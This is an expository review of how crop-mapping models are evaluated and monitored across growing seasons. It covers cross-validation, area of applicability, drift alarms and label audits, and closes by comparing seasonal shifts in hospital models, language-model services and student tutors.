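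They recommend a separate probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. Its error estimate is unbiased even if some test points lie next to training points, because many of the map's pixels do too.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, think both sides are partly right. They repeated the Amazon simulation with two more sampling plans, choosing folds so that the distances from test points to training points matched those from the map's pixels to training points. This method gave reliable estimates except when the whole map lay outside the sampled region, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

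The right test depends on how people will use the model, which resolves most of the dispute. Hornung and colleagues likewise say that, for many kinds of data, test cases should resemble the new cases the model will be applied to. For a Swiss agency, those are the same fields in a new year, so Lauber and colleagues were right to hold out years and not places. A company that wants to sell the model in Austria needs to hold out both.

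A probability sample cannot include seasons that haven't happened, however. An agency can sample the fields of 2026 to measure the accuracy of that year's map, but only once the season has come. Before then, the only evidence comes from past years, and treating them as representative of 2026 requires an assumption about the climate and the farms.

### Where a score applies

Even a sound error estimate holds only for conditions like those in the data used to make it. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to identify a model's area of applicability, which they define as the area where its average error should match its cross-validation error.

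Their program takes the model's input variables at each new place, puts them on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model. It then finds the distance d_k from the new place k to the most similar training point, and divides it by the average distance d̄ between training points:

DI_k = d_k / d̄.

This dissimilarity index is 0 for an exact match and grows as the place becomes less like the training data. To set a limit, the program computes the index for each training point, using only distances to points in other folds, and takes the 95th percentile. Places with an index above this limit lie outside the area.

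The same calculation works for seasons. A hypothetical model has one input, the warmth accumulated by 1 April, and four training seasons with 280, 300, 320 and 340 degree-days. The average distance between pairs of seasons is 33, and every season is 20 from its nearest neighbour, so the limit is 20/33 = 0.6. A new season with 350 degree-days is 10 from the nearest training season, so its index is 10/33 = 0.3, below the limit. A winter with 53% more degree-days than the average of the four would have 474 and an index of 4, far above the limit.

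Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks based on Europe's climate. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside it was much larger. In one example, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the real error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. Disagreement among a random forest's trees, a common measure of its uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the real error.

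In another example they clustered the training points. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021, and held-out clusters gave 0.039. Each estimate was about right within the area it applied to, where the actual errors were 0.024 and 0.043, but the area for random folds was much smaller. Leaf-disease and weed scores from random splits are probably also fairly accurate, but only for a few familiar fields.

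Several weaknesses remain, most of which Meyer and Pebesma list. The simulated answers depended strictly on the input variables, so unfamiliar inputs caused most of the error, which is unlikely on a real farm. An unfamiliar place may also be easy to predict. One odd training point can make a place look familiar, so the method's software, described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), also counts the training points within the limit. The tests used random forests, which measure each variable's importance, but many neural networks have no simple equivalent of that measure.

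The index's most serious weakness for seasons is that it uses only the inputs. If early wheat looked like winter barley in an ordinary year, the index would be low and the model would be wrong. Linnenbrink and colleagues note more generally that if a model lacks an important variable, a new region can look familiar even though different relationships hold there. The method can therefore show that a season lies outside the range of earlier ones, but a low index doesn't prove that a season lies within that range.

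### A break that was not seasonal

Some changes between one year's images and the next have nothing to do with weather. On 25 January 2022 the European Space Agency, which runs the Sentinel-2 satellites, began adding 1,000 to the pixel values in its reflectance files. The files store reflectance multiplied by 10,000, so the change equals 0.1. The agency wanted to keep the slightly negative values that can occur in very dark pixels instead of setting them to zero. Users have to subtract 1,000 from the pixel values in newer files to compare them with older ones.

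Leaving the offset in has a large effect. A dense wheat canopy might reflect 5% of red light and 40% of near-infrared, which gives an NDVI of 0.35/0.45 = 0.78. The offset raises those values to 15% and 50%, and the NDVI falls to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. A model trained on 2019 to 2021 would treat every dense crop in the country as much thinner in 2022.

No number of earlier seasons could have prepared a model for this, and a leave-one-year-out test on those three years would not have revealed the problem. Using thermal time would not have helped either. But an engineer who has read the agency's notice can correct the inputs with one known constant and no labels. This is an unusually clear example of a case where a model needs only a correction to its inputs.

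The Swiss data also spans the change, with three seasons before it and four after. Lauber and colleagues do not mention it, but they probably removed the offset. Otherwise, the error should have hurt the 2021 test most, because four of its five training years came after the change, and the 2021 scores are close to average. In a benchmark that left the offset in, a change in file format would look like a difference between seasons.

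### What a robustness claim should state

Developers who claim that a crop map is robust to the season should report the number of held-out seasons before the number of pixels, and each season's score along with the mean. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, object that a single figure for a world map hides the differences between continents. An average over years hides a bad year in the same way. They also want researchers to publish global maps only with proper measures of accuracy, both overall and place by place.

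A claim about accuracy in a future season also needs two comparisons. Comparing the model with one trained on labels from the test year shows how much of the error comes from the change of season. Comparing it with an old map, reused as the prediction, shows how much of the accuracy comes from land that never changes. Developers should report what stayed the same between training and test, such as the fields, the satellites and the version of the data files. They should say if they chose the model's settings after seeing the test years, because those years are then no longer a fair test of how the model will do in an unseen year.

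A defensible claim about TSViT would be that its mean IoU was 44.6 to 51.3% in five held-out Swiss seasons, lowest after the warm winter of 2024, and would probably be between 40 and 56% in a sixth season on the same land. The claim would also note that copying the previous year's declarations scores about 38%, and that nobody has measured how much TSViT loses compared with a model trained on data from the same year. It would apply to maps made at the end of the season from correctly adjusted Sentinel-2 images, but not to maps made in June, Austrian fields or a new satellite.

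## Whether a bad season can be noticed before labels arrive

An agency using a crop map in June would want to know whether this season's accuracy will be near the top or bottom of its likely range, but the declarations that could settle this arrive months later. Supporters of unsupervised adaptation must assume that the images and the model's own output give some warning before then, since their methods learn only from these. Supporters of yearly refitting doubt it, because a model can go wrong while its output looks normal. The easiest potential warning to obtain is the model's confidence, which comes with every prediction.

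### A released crop model at 37 sites

Prithvi-EO-2.0 is NASA and IBM's 600-million-parameter foundation model for satellite images. In pretraining, it learned to fill in hidden parts of Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. Its developers also released a version for crop mapping, fine-tuned on about 5,000 labelled American samples. This version takes three images of a place from different dates and assigns each pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat, forest or open water.

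Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested the released model without changing its weights, as a new user would. They ran it at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared each result with a published crop map of the same year. They also ran the older Prithvi-EO-1.0, which has 100 million parameters, on the same images.

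| Region | Sites | Mean overall accuracy | Mean macro-F1 | Accuracy gain over Prithvi-EO-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.646 | 0.336 | 0.055 |
| South America | 7 | 0.552 | 0.188 | 0.068 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.457 | 0.162 | 0.041 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.402 | 0.245 | 0.105 |

Accuracy was 0.65 in the United States but 0.40 in Europe, and varied widely within each region. Kolluru and colleagues conclude that the newer model helps more as the shift grows. Europe fits that pattern, but Canada, the second-weakest region, had the smallest gain.

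Some of the loss has little to do with how well the model recognizes crops. The European reference map is only about 80% accurate, so even a perfect model would lose points when scored against it. The 13 classes also fit some regions poorly. When Kolluru and colleagues merged the three pairs of classes that the model confused most, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on average and by 19 in Canada. Merging classes can never lower overall accuracy, so the rise in macro-F1 from 0.244 to 0.313 is better evidence that the finer distinctions were hurting performance.

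The dates of the three images matter too, and the user chooses them. This allowed a test in which only the timing changed.

### Eight maps made from the wrong months

At eight of the sites, Kolluru and colleagues made a second map of the same land in the same year, deliberately using images from outside the growing season. The table shows each measure for the well-timed map and then for the mistimed one. (The last column is a measure of uncertainty explained below.)

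| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.844 → 0.359 | 0.846 → 0.760 | 0.484 → 0.763 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.761 → 0.102 | 0.779 → 0.565 | 0.676 → 1.239 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.688 → 0.559 | 0.658 → 0.635 | 1.052 → 1.119 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.455 → 0.229 | 0.568 → 0.524 | 1.258 → 1.361 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.690 → 0.433 | 0.749 → 0.619 | 0.773 → 1.086 |
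| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.430 → 0.187 | 0.616 → 0.610 | 1.104 → 1.165 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.562 → 0.532 | 0.589 → 0.560 | 1.142 → 1.315 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.642 → 0.477 | 0.666 → 0.606 | 0.898 → 1.205 |

At Urbana, accuracy fell from 0.761 to 0.102, while mean confidence fell only from 0.78 to 0.57. A user relying on confidence would have expected more than half the pixels to be right, but only about one in ten was. At Kearney, the model assigned 39% of the scene to the class "other", up from under 1%, with a mean confidence of 0.77, but almost none of those pixels belonged to that class. Errors made with a confidence of at least 0.5 covered between 12% and 51% of each mistimed map.

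F1 scores for crops fell to between 12 and 19% of their in-season values, while classes such as water and buildings kept 66 to 93%. A lake looks much the same on any date, but corn and soybean differ mainly in how they change over the summer.

Confidence stayed high partly because the softmax probabilities always sum to 1 over the 13 classes, so the model still has to assign an image of bare winter soil to one of them. A high value means only that one class scored well above the others.

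This experiment tests mistimed input, a much harsher change than the ordinary difference between years. A warm spring shifts the greenness curves by weeks, whereas these images largely missed the growing season. A user could also avoid the mistake by checking the dates. Confidence was much better calibrated over the five held-out Swiss seasons, where U-TAE and TSViT had calibration errors below 2%. In 2024, the hardest of those years, accuracy fell by a few points, compared with about sixty in the mistimed experiment.

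Evidence from other maps is mixed. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) compared a map's uncertainty with separately collected reference labels and found a calibration error of 8.1%, low enough for the uncertainty to show users which areas are doubtful. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* reports that the makers of WorldCereal, a global crop map, warn that its confidence layer "does not reflect actual accuracy". Confidence seems to be a fair guide to accuracy only when a season resembles the training data, and a user without labels cannot tell from the confidence whether it does.

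### Monte Carlo dropout

Kolluru and colleagues recommend a different signal, the entropy of predictions made with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network on the same image many times, each time with different units missing. The program averages the class probabilities over the runs and computes the entropy of the average, the measure of uncertainty that TimeMatch also uses. For 13 classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.56, when all are equally likely.

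Suppose one run gives a pixel a 90% chance of being wheat and 10% of being barley, and the next run gives the reverse. Each run looks confident, with an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50% for each crop, with an entropy of 0.69. If the runs agree, averaging changes nothing. Averaging therefore raises the entropy when the answer depends on which units are present, as it may for inputs unlike the training data.

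With 20 runs per image, entropy rose at all eight mistimed sites. Kolluru and colleagues attribute this to a signal of uncertainty that remains in the network but is not reflected in its ordinary confidence.

Kolluru and colleagues judge confidence and entropy by different standards, which makes the comparison look more favourable to dropout than it is. They count confidence as having failed at seven of the eight sites because accuracy fell much further than confidence did, but they count entropy as having succeeded simply because it rose. Confidence fell at all eight sites, so it also succeeded by the easier standard.

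It is also unclear how much of the rise came from dropout. The released model has dropout only in its last stage, and the individual runs chose the same class as the ordinary prediction for 98 to 99.6% of pixels, so most of the entropy probably reflects how the ordinary probabilities were spread across classes. If the top class has probability 0.6 and one other class has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If four other classes share the 0.4 equally, the entropy is 1.23, although the confidence is still 0.6. An agency could calculate entropy from a single ordinary run, and comparing it with the 20-run version would show whether the additional runs are worth the extra computation.

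Entropy is also hard to use as an alarm because its normal level differs so much between places. The mistimed map of Kearney had an entropy of 0.763, and a single threshold low enough to catch it would also flag six of the eight well-timed maps. Each site would need its own baseline from earlier seasons. The size of the rise is a weak guide to how much accuracy has fallen. In Romania accuracy fell by 24 points and entropy rose by 0.06, while in France accuracy fell by 3 points and entropy rose by 0.17.

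The best evidence on ordinary year-to-year changes comes from the Swiss tests by Turkoglu and colleagues. Monte Carlo dropout gave U-TAE the second-best calibration of the methods they compared, behind their own T³S, and raised accuracy only modestly. Better calibration makes a model's confidence more reliable on average over a year, but nobody has shown that dropout entropy would have distinguished 2024 from the other Swiss seasons while it was happening.

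### How often alarms go off for nothing

An engineer can also watch only the model's inputs. A drift alarm compares recent data with a reference sample, usually from training, and goes off when a statistical test finds a difference. Because the test uses no labels, it can find a shift only if P(x) has changed (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*). An alarm on the images would therefore miss volunteer corn.

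False alarms accumulate quickly. A test at the 5% level goes off one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If a program runs twenty independent tests, one for each of twenty image features, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, running each at 0.25% brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but it makes small real shifts harder to detect.

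Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over simulated 30-day periods. Each day's batch came at random from the same census records as the reference, so every alarm was false. The worst detector was the Population Stability Index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up

(a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i),

where a_i is the share of new data in bin i and e_i is the share of reference data. Singh used ten bins and the customary threshold of 0.2.

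| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Small batches fail because of sampling noise. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50 records, that is 0.18, which is close to the threshold. The data had 14 features, and any of them could exceed the threshold by chance.

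A detector that rarely gives false alarms may also miss real shifts. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole records instead of one feature at a time, gave almost no false alarms but missed every shift that Singh introduced, including a 20-year change in people's ages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used to trigger retraining, did best. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and went off on 90% of the days after the 20-year change, but on only 30% after a 5-year change.

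Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it at every batch size. The "uncorrected" tests may already have included the correction, since a single uncorrected test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days and these tests gave fewer than one.

Satellite maps have the opposite problem, because their samples are enormous. With a million pixels in each sample, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level detects a shift whenever the two cumulative distributions differ anywhere by more than about 0.2 percentage points. No two springs are that similar. The test also treats pixels from the same spring as independent, so it greatly overstates the statistical significance of the difference. A more useful alarm would measure the size of the difference and compare it with the usual difference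 between years.

Repeating a test over time also makes false alarms more likely. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, monitored a classifier's error rates within each class. With a threshold meant for a single check, 8% to 68% of runs contained a false alarm. They therefore simulated entire runs to set a threshold at which only 5% of runs without a change would raise any alarm.

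That worked on shuffled data, but on electricity-market and flight records in their original order, the same thresholds gave false alarms in 68 to 99% of runs. When Prati and de Faria set the thresholds on data in the original order, the false alarms stopped, but the alarm missed almost all the damage they had deliberately introduced. The records varied so much that an alarm with thresholds wide enough to allow for ordinary variation also missed real faults. Seasons cause the same difficulty on farms, but because they recur, an alarm can account for much of their effect.

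### Comparing April with April

Suppose an agency tracks the average greenness (NDVI) of a farming region and records the following monthly values in a normal year.

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first alarm compares each month with the whole year. The twelve monthly values have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.16, and the alarm goes off when a month is more than two standard deviations from the mean, either below 0.12 or above 0.78. The second alarm compares each month with the same month in earlier years. If a month's value varies between years with a standard deviation of 0.03, April's normal range is 0.39 to 0.51 and July's is 0.79 to 0.91.

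| Month | Greenness | Whole-year reference | Same-month reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal July | 0.85 | Alarm | No alarm |
| Abnormally early April | 0.60 | No alarm | Alarm |

The whole-year alarm goes off every July, when nothing is wrong, so staff would soon learn to ignore it. It also misses the abnormal April, because 0.60 is an ordinary value for June. The same-month alarm stays silent in a normal July and goes off in the abnormal April.

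The second alarm can miss slow change if the agency updates its reference every year. Suppose a warming climate raises April greenness by 0.01 a year, and the reference is the average of the last five Aprils. That average trails the current April by three years' change, or 0.03, which is within the limit of 0.06, so the alarm never goes off. After 15 years a typical April reaches 0.60, the value that counted as abnormal at the start. With a fixed reference of 0.45, the alarm would go off in the seventh year. An agency can use the updated reference to catch unusual seasons and the fixed one to catch slow change.

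An alarm based on a fixed reference would then go off every year until someone replaced the reference. That is reasonable if the model is as old as the reference. If the agency has refitted the model since, the reference should come from the years in the new training data.

Business data show how much the choice of reference can matter. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) studies a system that warns a company about customers who are spending less. The system compared six months of spending with the six months before, so a customer entering a quiet season looked like one in decline. The rate of apparent decline ranged from 2.4% for comparisons centred on April to 9.3% for October.

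Using the same six months of the previous year as the reference removed 28 to 50% of the flags in the company's data and 37 to 69% in three public datasets. It also cut the list of customers for staff to contact from 119 to 79. But this comparison needs an extra year of records, and it misses a customer whose spending drops and then stays low, because by the next year the reference is low as well. The extra year matters on farms, where seven seasons of images include only seven Aprils from which to estimate a normal range.

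The reference should also use the same measure of time as the model. An alarm based on calendar dates will go off in a warm spring, even if the model uses thermal time (accumulated warmth) and handles the early growth well. Indexing the reference by thermal time would remove that alarm and keep those with other causes, such as flooding or a changed file format.

### Harmless changes and harmful ones

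A detector can correctly flag a change that does no damage. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined this for foundation models that classify rows of a table. In four datasets, covering hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and census records, the inputs changed but accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm, 4.84 points. All five standard detectors, including one that used only the model's own confidence, separated the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random shifted case above a random unshifted one, so guessing gives 0.5. An operator who refitted the model at every such alarm would have used labels for little gain.

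With labels, a program can at least distinguish two kinds of change. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, trains two classifiers to guess whether an item comes from an older window of data or a recent one. The first receives only the input x, and the second also receives the label y. If Z stands for the window, the information that an item carries about Z splits into two parts,

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

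The first part is positive when P(x) has changed. The second is positive only under concept shift, when the second classifier guesses better than the first. Volunteer corn would show up in the second part, while a run of foggy days would ideally show up only in the first. If the two windows barely overlap, the program reports that it cannot compare them, which would probably happen with the winter images of Urbana.

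Oda tested the method on artificial streams with one known change or none. It made no errors in 40 runs, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Distinguishing a change in inputs alone from a change in the rule linking inputs to labels also saved labels. Retraining after a change in inputs alone used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, whereas retraining on a stream where the rule had changed raised it from 60.4% to 86.2%.

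The recommendation to keep the model when only the inputs have changed is risky on farms. The leaf-disease networks trained on laboratory photographs failed in the field even though the correct labels were the same there. Oda's model still worked after the inputs changed because the rule it had learned also held for the new inputs. A network trained on a narrow set of images often hasn't learned such a rule.

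When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 items, the program took 2,300 items instead of 1,300 to detect a change in the rule. With a delay of 2,000 items, it took 3,300. The delay did not affect detection of a change in the inputs. If a crop map's labels come out after harvest, an alarm can therefore detect unusual images in April, but it can't detect a change in what the images mean until the season is over.

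### Filling in for labels that have not arrived

Prati and de Faria estimate current performance by using the model's probabilities in place of the missing labels. They first calibrate the probabilities using labels that have already arrived. If the model then predicts wheat for a parcel with 80% probability, the parcel counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an error. When the declaration arrives, the program replaces the 0.8 with 1 if the prediction was right or 0 if it was wrong.

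The estimate's error depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. Prati and de Faria varied the calibration in a simulated stream where some labels never arrived, and the error in estimated recall rose in proportion to the miscalibration. On a stream of more than 500,000 flights, the raw model's confidence averaged 73% and its accuracy 64%. Filling in the missing labels with raw probabilities gave an accuracy estimate nine points higher than the estimate from the available labels alone, about the size of the model's overconfidence. Recalibration reduced the difference to under two points.

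The method works best when labels are only slightly late. If every label takes longer to arrive than the monitored period lasts, as with a crop map in June, the estimate relies entirely on the model's own probabilities. At Urbana, it would have put accuracy at about 57% when the true figure was 10%. The calibration step would not have helped much, because the model was almost perfectly calibrated on the well-timed images that would have supplied the labels.

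### What a few random labels add

An agency can also send surveyors to randomly chosen parcels. This gives it the kind of probability sample that Wadoux and colleagues recommend, so its accuracy estimate is unbiased even if the images don't show what has changed. The estimate's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p and n parcels.

A small audit can catch a large failure. If the map of Urbana had its usual 76% accuracy, the chance of finding five or fewer correct answers among 20 random points would be about two in a million. The mistimed map would have given about two correct answers. But a small audit will usually miss the loss of a few percentage points that separates an ordinary season from a slightly bad one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 76% to 71% at the 5% significance level, the agency would need to check about 600 parcels.

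The model's confidence can stretch the labels further. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if a model's error rises above its level before deployment, and tests for this with a controlled rate of false alarms. Prediction-powered methods in general start from the model's own estimate and correct it with the audited cases:

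accuracy ≈ average confidence on all parcels + average of (correct − confidence) on audited parcels,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. At Urbana the first term would be 0.57 and the second about −0.47, which gives the true 0.10. Where confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the differences in the second term vary little and a smaller audit is enough. Where it doesn't, the estimate is still unbiased but slightly noisier than simple counting.

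The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. In one simulation by Prati and de Faria, the system labelled every case the model approved but only a tenth of those the model flagged, and recall measured on the labelled cases was 43 points too low. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection removed nearly all of this bias but made the estimate noisier. Similarly, a farmer who checks only the spots a sprayer treated will find the soybeans it sprayed by mistake but none of the weeds it missed, so he also needs random pictures from places it didn't spray.

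Rare classes are the hardest to audit. A crop on 2% of parcels has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of being absent from a random sample of 100, and a sample with one or two such parcels gives little evidence of the map's accuracy on them. A rare class is even more likely to be missed if its cases cluster and the sample is a run of consecutive cases. In a time-ordered record of card payments, Prati and de Faria found no fraud in 38% of windows of 1,000 payments. The same calculation gives only 18%, because it doesn't account for frauds coming in bursts. Weeds grow in patches, so an audit should take its pictures from all over the field rather than from a single pass.

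An alarm and an audit work well together, since an alarm in April can prompt a visit even though there are too few new labels to refit the model. A surveyor in April can identify winter wheat but cannot tell from a bare field whether the farmer will sow maize or soybean, so an audit of the summer crops has to wait until the plants come up.

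## Whether the lessons hold for other deployed AI systems

Growing seasons recur every year, and a thermometer is enough to track their progress. Other AI systems also work under recurring conditions. Hospitals see more respiratory illness each winter, chatbots are busiest in working hours, and students ask for help before exams. If these cycles are as regular and easy to track as a crop's, engineers can borrow three practices from agricultural vision: comparing each period with the same phase of earlier cycles, refitting models with data from past phases, and claiming robustness only over the cycles they have tested. If not, these practices could mislead them.

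### Winter illness in hospitals

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) infects the airways and puts many small children in hospital. In temperate climates its cases begin around October, peak in January and February and end by May. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Online Transfer Learning for RSV Case Detection*, used records of 2.26 million visits to five emergency departments around Pittsburgh between 2011 and 2020. They trained one classifier on each past season, running from June to May, to tell from a patient's signs and symptoms whether the patient had RSV. A further classifier learned from the current season's patients as they arrived. The program's answer is a weighted average,

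f = w_1 f_1 + … + w_n f_n + w_T f_T,

where f_1 to f_n come from past seasons and f_T from the current one.

After each patient j, the program multiplies the weight of any classifier that was wrong by √j / (√j + α), where α is greater than 1. It also multiplies the current season's weight by βj, where β is below 1. If β is 0.01, for example, this factor reduces the current season's weight before patient 100 and increases it afterward. Past seasons therefore have most of the weight in the first weeks, but the new season's data soon outweigh them.

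This combination did better than three sets of fixed weights and than updating an old model with new patients. Classifiers from recent seasons did well and those from 2012 to 2014 did worst, so something was probably changing slowly in addition to the yearly cycle, either in the illness or in how doctors recorded it. The labels were diagnosis codes that hospitals entered at discharge, so they were available much sooner than crop declarations are.

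The share of patients who are ill also changes with the season, and this alone can make a system less reliable. *Validating International Classification of Disease 10th Revision algorithms* tested fixed rules that identify influenza admissions from diagnosis codes. In November and May, the rules missed more cases and a larger share of their flags were false. Their specificity, the share of patients without influenza whom they left unflagged, was at least 98% in every month.

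Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a rule finds 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. When 10% of admissions have influenza, 89% of the flagged patients have it. When only 1% of admissions do, the same rule is right about 41% of the patients it flags. This is label shift, as when crop shares change. Label shift cannot explain why the rules also missed more cases, which may happen because doctors test for influenza less when they do not expect it.

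Models that predict admissions show a weaker seasonal effect. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. The model's AUROC for telling admitted patients from discharged ones stayed between 0.844 and 0.887. Its error in estimating how many beds the hospital would need rose from almost zero on the training years to an average of 7.4 beds a day.

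Williams and colleagues found that this drift was clearest over years. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, which is summer in Perth, during Western Australia's first large wave of COVID-19. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* describes a British admission model that was stable week by week until the pandemic, when its performance dropped slightly. Both results suggest that an ordinary winter does little harm, at least to a model already trained on winter data, and that larger losses come from events outside the seasonal cycle.

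### Daily and weekly cycles in language models

Most people use language models through a provider's servers, where the load rises and falls with the working day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether the quality of the answers rises and falls too. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they asked one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same multiple-choice question ten times every three hours, with the same wording and settings, and collected 6,930 answers. The question, about batteries and bulbs, came from the German Physics Olympiad. Each of the four options that the model judged correctly earned a quarter of a point.

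The scores averaged 0.632, with no upward or downward trend. Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves were stronger than a threshold they set by shuffling the data. Their lengths were 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. By their calculation, these waves account for 20% of the variance in the scores, and the combined wave spans 0.139 from its highest to its lowest point.

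Surprisingly, none of the six waves lasts 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. When a weekly wave modulates a daily one, the result contains waves at

1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles a day,

which last 21 and 28 hours. The first matches a wave they found. The second is some way from 30.9 hours, and they put the difference down to the limited resolution of their data.

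One proposed explanation for the cycle in scores is that busy providers may shorten prompts or send some requests to compressed versions of a model, which would keep replies fast but make them worse. A copy running on a researcher's own computer would not share servers with anyone, so its scores should show no such cycle if this hypothesis is right.

The evidence for a cycle is much weaker than the 20% figure implies. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.26/√10 = 0.082, or a variance of 0.0068. The variance of the whole series, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.0069. Chance differences between samples of ten answers therefore explain nearly all of the variation, so a cycle is unlikely to explain a fifth of it.

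The number of waves is also consistent with chance. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level, so four or five should pass even if there is no cycle. Four or five chance waves of the size found would make up about 15% of the variance. A real cycle of a point or so could still be hidden in the data, but these results do not establish one.

The cycle in load is much better documented. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) released a record of 6.12 billion requests that 315,000 users sent to one hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Throughout the year, traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (GMT) and lower overnight and at weekends.

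Over the year, the number of requests also rose to a peak in late summer and autumn and then fell, while prompts grew longer and replies shorter. Because the data cover only one year, the autumn peak could be seasonal or could reflect the platform's own growth and decline. The data include when each request arrived, how long it was and how fast the reply came, but not whether the reply was right. They would support Tschisgale and Wulff's hypothesis only if heavy load also made answers worse, which nobody has shown.

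### Students before an exam

Universities set their own cycle and publish it in advance. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tutors. Use of four optional tutors clustered around assessments, and one of them received 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week. A fifth assistant, which students could use for all their coursework, had no such spike.

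Messages changed in length as well as number, with the same students writing messages 36 to 96% shorter in assessment periods than at other times. This shift in the tutors' inputs probably recurs, though one semester of data cannot confirm that. Kobler and colleagues measured how students behaved, not whether the tutors' answers got worse. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found heavy use in the evenings and at night among about 2,000 students, which is also evidence about volume rather than answer quality.

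### Why farming may be a special case

A crop's cycle has a physical cause, temperature, that engineers can measure without labels. Few other cycles have a cause that is as easy to measure. A user of a hosted language model cannot see how busy the servers are, and the timing of an RSV season depends on how much people mix as well as on the weather.

Unlike crops, patients and doctors respond to a model's predictions, and their responses can make the model less accurate. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which using models worsened their performance and that of other models. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, and staff treat her early and save her. Her record now pairs the warning signs with a good outcome, so a model refitted on such records will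 underestimate the danger of those signs. Farming has this problem to some extent, because weeds that a sprayer misses set seed, and the next year's field may contain more of the kind it misses.

Outside agriculture, many shifts come from changes in how an organisation works. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. The models stayed the same, but their performance declined after deployment. The decline was more closely associated with changes in which data reached the models, and when, than with changes in the patients. Unlike a seasonal shift, a new laboratory procedure or record form may never reverse.

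Providers change their models too, sometimes without notice. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models on about a hundred everyday tasks once a day. In a trial run in late July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the same name differ between hosting companies in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they handle errors. A reference from last year may therefore describe what is in effect a different system.

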